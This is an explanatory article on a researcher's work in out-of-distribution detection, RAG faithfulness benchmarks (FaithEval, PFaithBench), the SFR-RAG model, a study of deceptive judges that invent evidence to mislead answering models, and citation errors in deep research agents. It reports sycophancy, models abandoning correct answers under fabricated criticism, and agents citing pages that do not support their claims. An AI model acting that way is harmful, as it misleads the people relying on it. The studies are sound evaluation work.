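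The next table compares detectors on the thousand ImageNet classes. CLIP-B and CLIP-L are the smaller and larger versions of CLIP. For the trained CLIP detectors, Ming and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image embeddings. MOS, by Huang and Li, sorts classes into groups.

| Detector | Model | Trained on ImageNet labels | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | CLIP-B | No | 42.74% | 90.77% |
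| MCM | CLIP-L | No | 38.17% | 91.49% |
| MOS | BiT | Yes | 39.97% | 90.11% |
| Softmax baseline | CLIP-L | Yes | 53.71% | 85.68% |
| Energy score | CLIP-B | Yes | 35.92% | 92.26% |
| Energy score | CLIP-L | Yes | 29.42% | 93.50% |

Ming and colleagues write that MCM outperforms methods that require training. With the larger CLIP, it beat MOS but did nearly nine points worse than the energy score on the same model. MCM's advantage is convenience, since a new task requires only a new list of class names. Averaging five versions of the prompt, such as "a blurry photo of a dog", lowered MCM's FPR95 with CLIP-L from 38.17% to 35.23%.

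MCM also did well on OOD images that resemble the known classes. When the ID data were ten ImageNet classes and the OOD data were twenty similar ones, such as wolves when the known classes included dogs, MCM's FPR95 was 5.00%, compared with 9.38% for the trained softmax baseline and 78.32% for the Mahalanobis score on CLIP's image embeddings. When Ming and colleagues swapped the two sets, MCM and the softmax baseline were about equal, at 12.91% and 12.51%.

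On the spurious inputs of Waterbirds, MCM had an FPR95 of 5.87%, compared with 39.57% for the trained baseline, whose training images contained the misleading backgrounds. Mahalanobis, which uses no text, did even better, at 2.21%. CLIP's image embeddings must therefore account for much of the success on Waterbirds, but the class names seem to matter more for telling wolves from dogs.

### Adapting CLIP with a few images

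MCM leaves CLIP unchanged, but users often adapt CLIP to their own classes. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) tested methods that keep both of CLIP's networks fixed and learn only a small addition, such as prompt vectors that replace "a photo of a". With 16 training images per class on Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects, the best such method lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 15.28% to 5.02%. On ImageNet, learned prompts brought the smaller CLIP model to 37.74%, about the same as the larger model without adaptation. The choice of score still mattered, as the softmax at CLIP's usual temperature did much worse than MCM. These results are consistent with the damage seen on Waterbirds, where training changed the classifier or the image network and the data contained a strong spurious correlation.

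Another way to adapt CLIP is to fetch extra images from the web. In *Understanding Retrieval-Augmented Task Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2024), Ming and Li retrieved up to 16 images per class from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image–text pairs, using either a class description or eight example images per class as the query. Image queries gave higher accuracy on all seven datasets because words are ambiguous. For example, "a photo of a cellphone" retrieves phones of every kind, but the test set contained models from the 2000s with physical keypads, and an example image finds more of those. Image queries have one advantage in this comparison, since they require labelled examples while text queries need only the class name. Retrieved images worked well only in combination with CLIP's original text-based prediction, and accuracy dropped considerably without it.

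Ming also worked on three studies that went beyond matching images with labels. According to Ming's thesis, the study with Adobe found that the position of text on the page is critical for detecting OOD documents, and it introduced a small add-on that gives language models this information. Work with Microsoft Research led to *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, a study of spatial reasoning in vision-language models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cites it among earlier work on the subject. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), which Ming co-wrote, tested whether such models withhold an answer when the correct option is missing, the options do not fit the question, or the question does not fit the image. Most of the models, including GPT-4V, struggled.

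### Where the methods stand now

Ming co-wrote a survey of OOD detection with vision-language models in 2025, but other groups developed the newer methods described here. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Zou and colleagues, covers embeddings trained from scratch and, like CIDER, aims to spread prototypes apart. CIDER moves its prototypes during training and may not reach the best arrangement. Zou and colleagues instead compute the widest possible spread before training, then draw the images towards those fixed positions. They report a 5.37% reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-100 compared with the best earlier methods, with less than half the computation.

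Other detectors now use MCM as a component. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from MCM with learned prompts and reduces the influence of cluttered backgrounds and of images that belong to none of the classes. This lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 8.6%.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, improved MCM without any training. MCM uses only the embedding from the last layer of CLIP's image network, but they average MCM scores from several layers. They choose the combination of layers whose scores on unlabelled ID images are most concentrated. With the smaller CLIP, average FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 42.27% to 30.70%, which is better than the 35.92% that the energy score reached with a trained classifier in 2022.

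Most of that gain came from images of textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.34% to 25.51%, so earlier layers evidently hold information about textures that the final embedding loses. On one of the two scene collections, however, the new method did worse than plain MCM, with an FPR95 of 45.58% instead of 37.41%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also found that combining layers helped SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model, less reliably than it helped CLIP.

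## Language models, retrieval and research agents at Salesforce, from 2024

At Salesforce, Ming studied whether a language model's answers agree with the documents it receives, and whether it declines to answer when those documents do not contain the answer. This problem is related to OOD detection.

The problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to give a language model information missing from its training data. A retriever searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the user's question. The system adds these passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. But the retriever may return passages that lack the answer, contradict one another or are false. The model may also ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training.

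Shafiq Joty and Zixuan Ke of Salesforce co-wrote all four of Ming's main papers on these subjects. Caiming Xiong, Xuan-Phi Nguyen and Austin Xu, also of Salesforce, and Jiayu Wang of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each worked on at least two.

### FaithEval: does the answer follow the documents?

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual hallucinations, which depart from established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the documents in the prompt. Their benchmark, which appeared at ICLR 2025, tests for faithfulness hallucinations with about 4,900 questions, each with a passage of several paragraphs.

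| Passage | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used transit in 2009, but the passage has those figures only for 2015 | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | One document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker, another calls it William Shakespeare | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | The question is why a tree branch floats, and the passage describes wood as magnetic | Wood is magnetic |

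For the unanswerable questions, a language model rewrote passages from ten existing datasets to remove the evidence for the answer. For the inconsistent ones, it wrote a version of the passage with fabricated evidence for a different answer, and the researchers joined this to the original. The counterfactual questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and the model wrote their passages from scratch.

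A second language model then checked that each passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowd workers judged every inconsistent passage, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. Human checks of the unanswerable passages showed over 98% agreement. For the counterfactual passages, a program checked only that every word of the intended answer appeared in the text, because a pilot study with people had given almost the same results.

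Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models released by September 2024. Every model scored lower on the unanswerable questions than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Its score on the original passages was close to the best result of 80.1%, so an ordinary reading test would not have revealed this weakness. According to the abstract, larger models are not necessarily more faithful, but on these questions the larger models in a family did better than the smaller ones.

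Accuracy on the inconsistent passages averaged 89.35% for the GPT-4 models and 5.8% for the Phi-3 models. Most models did about as well on the rewritten document alone as on the original, so the difficulty was in detecting that the two disagreed.

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any passage. With the counterfactual passages, an answer counted as correct only if it agreed with the false passage, and GPT-4o scored 47.5%. In many of the failures it probably gave the true answer instead. People who followed the passages scored 95% on a sample.

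The prompts for the first two kinds of passage tell the model when to reply "unknown" or "conflict". This helps with faulty passages but lowers accuracy on normal ones. Adding the "conflict" instruction to questions with normal passages reduced the average accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90% to 85%, and that of GPT-4o from 85% to 83%. Ming and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answers to what the user seems to expect. It resembles the trade-off in OOD detection, where a stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but rejects more ordinary ones. Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step improved results on both unanswerable and inconsistent passages, though the best model still reached only 71.8% on the unanswerable ones.

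### Should a model repeat a false document?

On the counterfactual questions, the highest score goes to the model that most consistently answers according to the passage, even when the passage makes a false claim such as that wood is magnetic. This is because the prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage. Someone who asks what a contract says about refunds wants to know its terms, even if they are unusual or unlawful.

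In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend the same distinction with an example. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct, but it is still a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues add that developers have to decide whether following instructions or stating facts matters more in a given application.

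The counterfactual part of FaithEval therefore measures how closely a model follows the passage it is given. A high score does not show that the model will answer correctly when a search returns a false page. Without the instruction to rely on the passage, repeating its false claims could be a fault.

### Testing each question with and without the evidence

The unanswerable questions have a different weakness, because a model that always replied "unknown" would get all of them right. FaithEval also includes scores for the original passages, where such a model would score poorly, but readers cannot tell from two separate averages how often a model handles both versions of the same question. A model that scores 75% on each could be right on both versions of anywhere from 50% to 75% of the questions.

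Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, therefore built a benchmark of 3,344 questions, PFaithBench, in which every question has two passages. One contains the evidence, and the other is nearly identical but lacks a key fact. If $y^+$ is the model's response to the sufficient passage and $y^-$ its response to the insufficient one, the strictest score is

$$P(y^+ = \text{correct},\; y^- = \text{abstain})$$

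They tested 39 models, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of a model separately. According to the paper's text, 35 clearly leaned towards answering too often, though the averages in its table give 34. One possible cause is that training with automatic rewards often treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help.

The separate averages don't show how often a model succeeds with both passages. In reasoning mode, Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, answered 81.4% of questions correctly with the sufficient passage and abstained on 43.4% with the insufficient one, but did both for only 33.8%. Without reasoning, it did both for 55.2%. This complicates FaithEval's finding that step-by-step reasoning helps, but the effect varied between models. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's joint score from 52.5% to 64.4%.

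Zhang and colleagues also trained models to abstain and ran into a problem that Ming had studied in images, where a classifier can rely on the water to identify waterbirds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one, so the model could earn its reward by recognizing the type of question. After training, it abstained on 61.7% of the single-fact questions whose answer was in the passage, up from 6.0%. Training on both answerable and unanswerable versions of each question avoided this and raised the joint score on single-fact questions from 39.5% to 75.3%.

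FaithEval is still in use. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used its unanswerable and inconsistent parts, 3,900 questions in all, to evaluate models that Thomson Reuters had adapted for legal, tax and journalistic work. They did not use the counterfactual part.

### SFR-RAG: a small model trained to use documents

The Salesforce group had already trained its own model for RAG, the 9-billion-parameter SFR-RAG, which Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2024) presented in *Towards Contextually Faithful LLMs*. They trained it to extract relevant facts from long passages, ignore distractions, recognize contradictions and abstain when the answer is missing.

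Chat models usually have separate roles for the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies, and retrieved documents get mixed in with one of these. SFR-RAG adds two more roles. Observation holds retrieved documents and tool results, while Thought holds the model's reasoning and its requests to use tools. Developers can then hide intermediate steps from users. The separation also makes it easier to train the model to disregard malicious instructions inside a document, because text in the Observation role is supposed to be information rather than a command.

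SFR-RAG's reported average on ContextualBench, a collection of seven existing question-answering datasets, was 63.44, compared with 59.47 for GPT-4o. However, its scores on the seven datasets average 63.82. GPT-4o did better on three of them, and SFR-RAG's largest lead was on 2WikiHopQA, where it scored 79.50 and GPT-4o scored 62.40. The same team built the model and assembled the benchmark, so the comparison is not independent, although other researchers created the component datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also tested SFR-RAG on FaithEval, which several of them had helped create, and found that the model's accuracy varied less than GPT-4o's across the three kinds of passage.

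According to the ACL Anthology's page on Ming, GemFilter (Findings of ACL 2026) uses a model's early layers to pick out the relevant parts of a long input before the full model processes them, which made it 2.4 times as fast as the best existing methods with 30% less GPU memory. Ming also worked on a 2025 study of further training for financial work, which produced a model called Llama-Fin.

### When a critic misleads the model

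In many agent systems, one model writes an answer and another, the judge, criticizes it so the first can improve it. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the criticism is wrong. In most experiments, the same model played both roles. The researchers instructed the answering model to assess the criticism carefully and revise its answer only if there was good reason to.

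The judges differed in intent and knowledge. Some objected to every answer, while others objected only to correct ones. Some merely expressed doubt, some invented evidence, and some quoted real web pages.

One round of baseless criticism cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 96.5% to 76.0%. The accuracy of o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, fell only from 98% to 93%. When a judge that objected to every answer also cited invented studies and statistics, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 54.6%, while o4-mini still reached 95.4%. Over four rounds of criticism, GPT-4o often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers.

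Ming and colleagues built WAFER-QA, a set of 1,282 questions, to test how models respond to evidence from the web. They kept a question only if a search agent found plausible support for a different answer in each of three attempts. Accuracy fell by more than 50% for most models, with o4-mini the exception. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because the selection favours questions on which sources disagree. But no model acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 27% of cases, even when told it could give several answers.

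GPT-4o failed in opposite ways on this test and on FaithEval, both of which used questions from ARC-Challenge. On FaithEval, when the prompt told it to rely on a false passage, it did so for only 47.5% of the questions. Here, when the prompt told it to be sceptical and a judge attacked its correct answers with invented evidence, it abandoned them on about 44% of the questions. The formats differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similar rates suggest that the instructions influenced GPT-4o less than they should have.

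### LiveResearchBench: research agents and their citations

A deep research agent searches the web at length and writes a report with citations. This is RAG on a larger scale, where the agent decides what to look for and may draw on hundreds of pages. In *LiveResearchBench* (2025), Wang, Ming and colleagues tested 17 such systems on 100 tasks that took over 1,500 hours of human work to prepare. Wang and Ming contributed equally.

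The team surveyed potential users about what they would ask such an agent, and experts drafted tasks based on the responses. Two existing research agents then suggested clarifying questions for each task, which the experts used to settle its scope, audience and format. Many tasks require information up to the day of the test, so a model cannot answer them from memory. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each task, and human experts reviewed it. For example, the checklist for a task about the US market for enterprise AI services has nine items, including whether the report gives the market's size in both 2024 and 2025.

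Their evaluation suite, DeepEval, has six measures:

- Presentation covers structure, grammar and formatting.
- Consistency falls with each contradiction inside the report.
- Coverage is the share of checklist items that the report satisfies.
- Depth of analysis comes from comparing two reports side by side.
- Citation association falls with each factual claim that lacks a source.
- Citation accuracy depends on whether the cited pages support the claims.

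Language models do the grading, which is itself difficult. In ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark Ming co-wrote, the best model barely reached 55% consistent accuracy at choosing between two answers based on supplied documents. Ming also worked on Hard2Verify (ACL 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find mistakes in individual steps of mathematical arguments. Most open-source checkers did worse on it than closed ones.

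Wang and colleagues found that when a model gave a report a single score out of ten, the score agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time, partly because a model that rated a report highly overall seldom checked it for faults. They therefore gave the models narrower tasks, such as listing contradictions or checking one item at a time, and averaged the results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement with human judgements then ranged from 82% for consistency to 100% for coverage.

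The table shows six of the 17 systems, all of which date from 2025. The average covers the four measures shown.

| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Citation association | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Deerflow+, using GPT-5 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
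| Grok-4 Heavy | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 51.9 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 44.9 | 61.6 |

Open Deep Research, Deerflow+ and Grok-4 Heavy divide the work among several agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems score highest on average. The table's scores support this, with the four multi-agent systems averaging 71.3 and the two single-agent groups about 65 each. But GPT-5 working alone came within a point of Open Deep Research, which runs on the same model. The extra agents improved presentation and citation but reduced coverage, probably because the system had to compress or drop material that no longer fitted into the model's context.

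The top three systems all ran on GPT-5, which also drafted the checklists and was one of the two judges. This may have favoured them, although the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had one of the lowest average scores in the comparison.

To measure citation accuracy, an agent opened each cited page and checked it against the claim. Wang and colleagues ran this test on three leading systems and two kinds of task. These are the average numbers of errors per report on market analysis:

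| System | Total | Unsupported claim | Irrelevant page | Invalid link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 43.8 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 74.2 | 61.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Open Deep Research | 91.9 | 68.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

Open Deep Research had the second-highest score of all 17 systems for attaching sources to its claims, but it made the most citation errors of these three. Readers who see a link after every sentence could overestimate how well the report is supported. The error totals are counts rather than rates, so a report with more citations has more chances for errors. If a claim cites five pages and none supports it, that adds five errors. The totals were lower on tasks that involved collecting information widely, from 19.2 for GPT-5 to 47.0 for Grok-4.

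Some developers now train models to cite accurately. Chen and colleagues, for example, rewarded Thomson for accurate citation and faithful use of sources during training.
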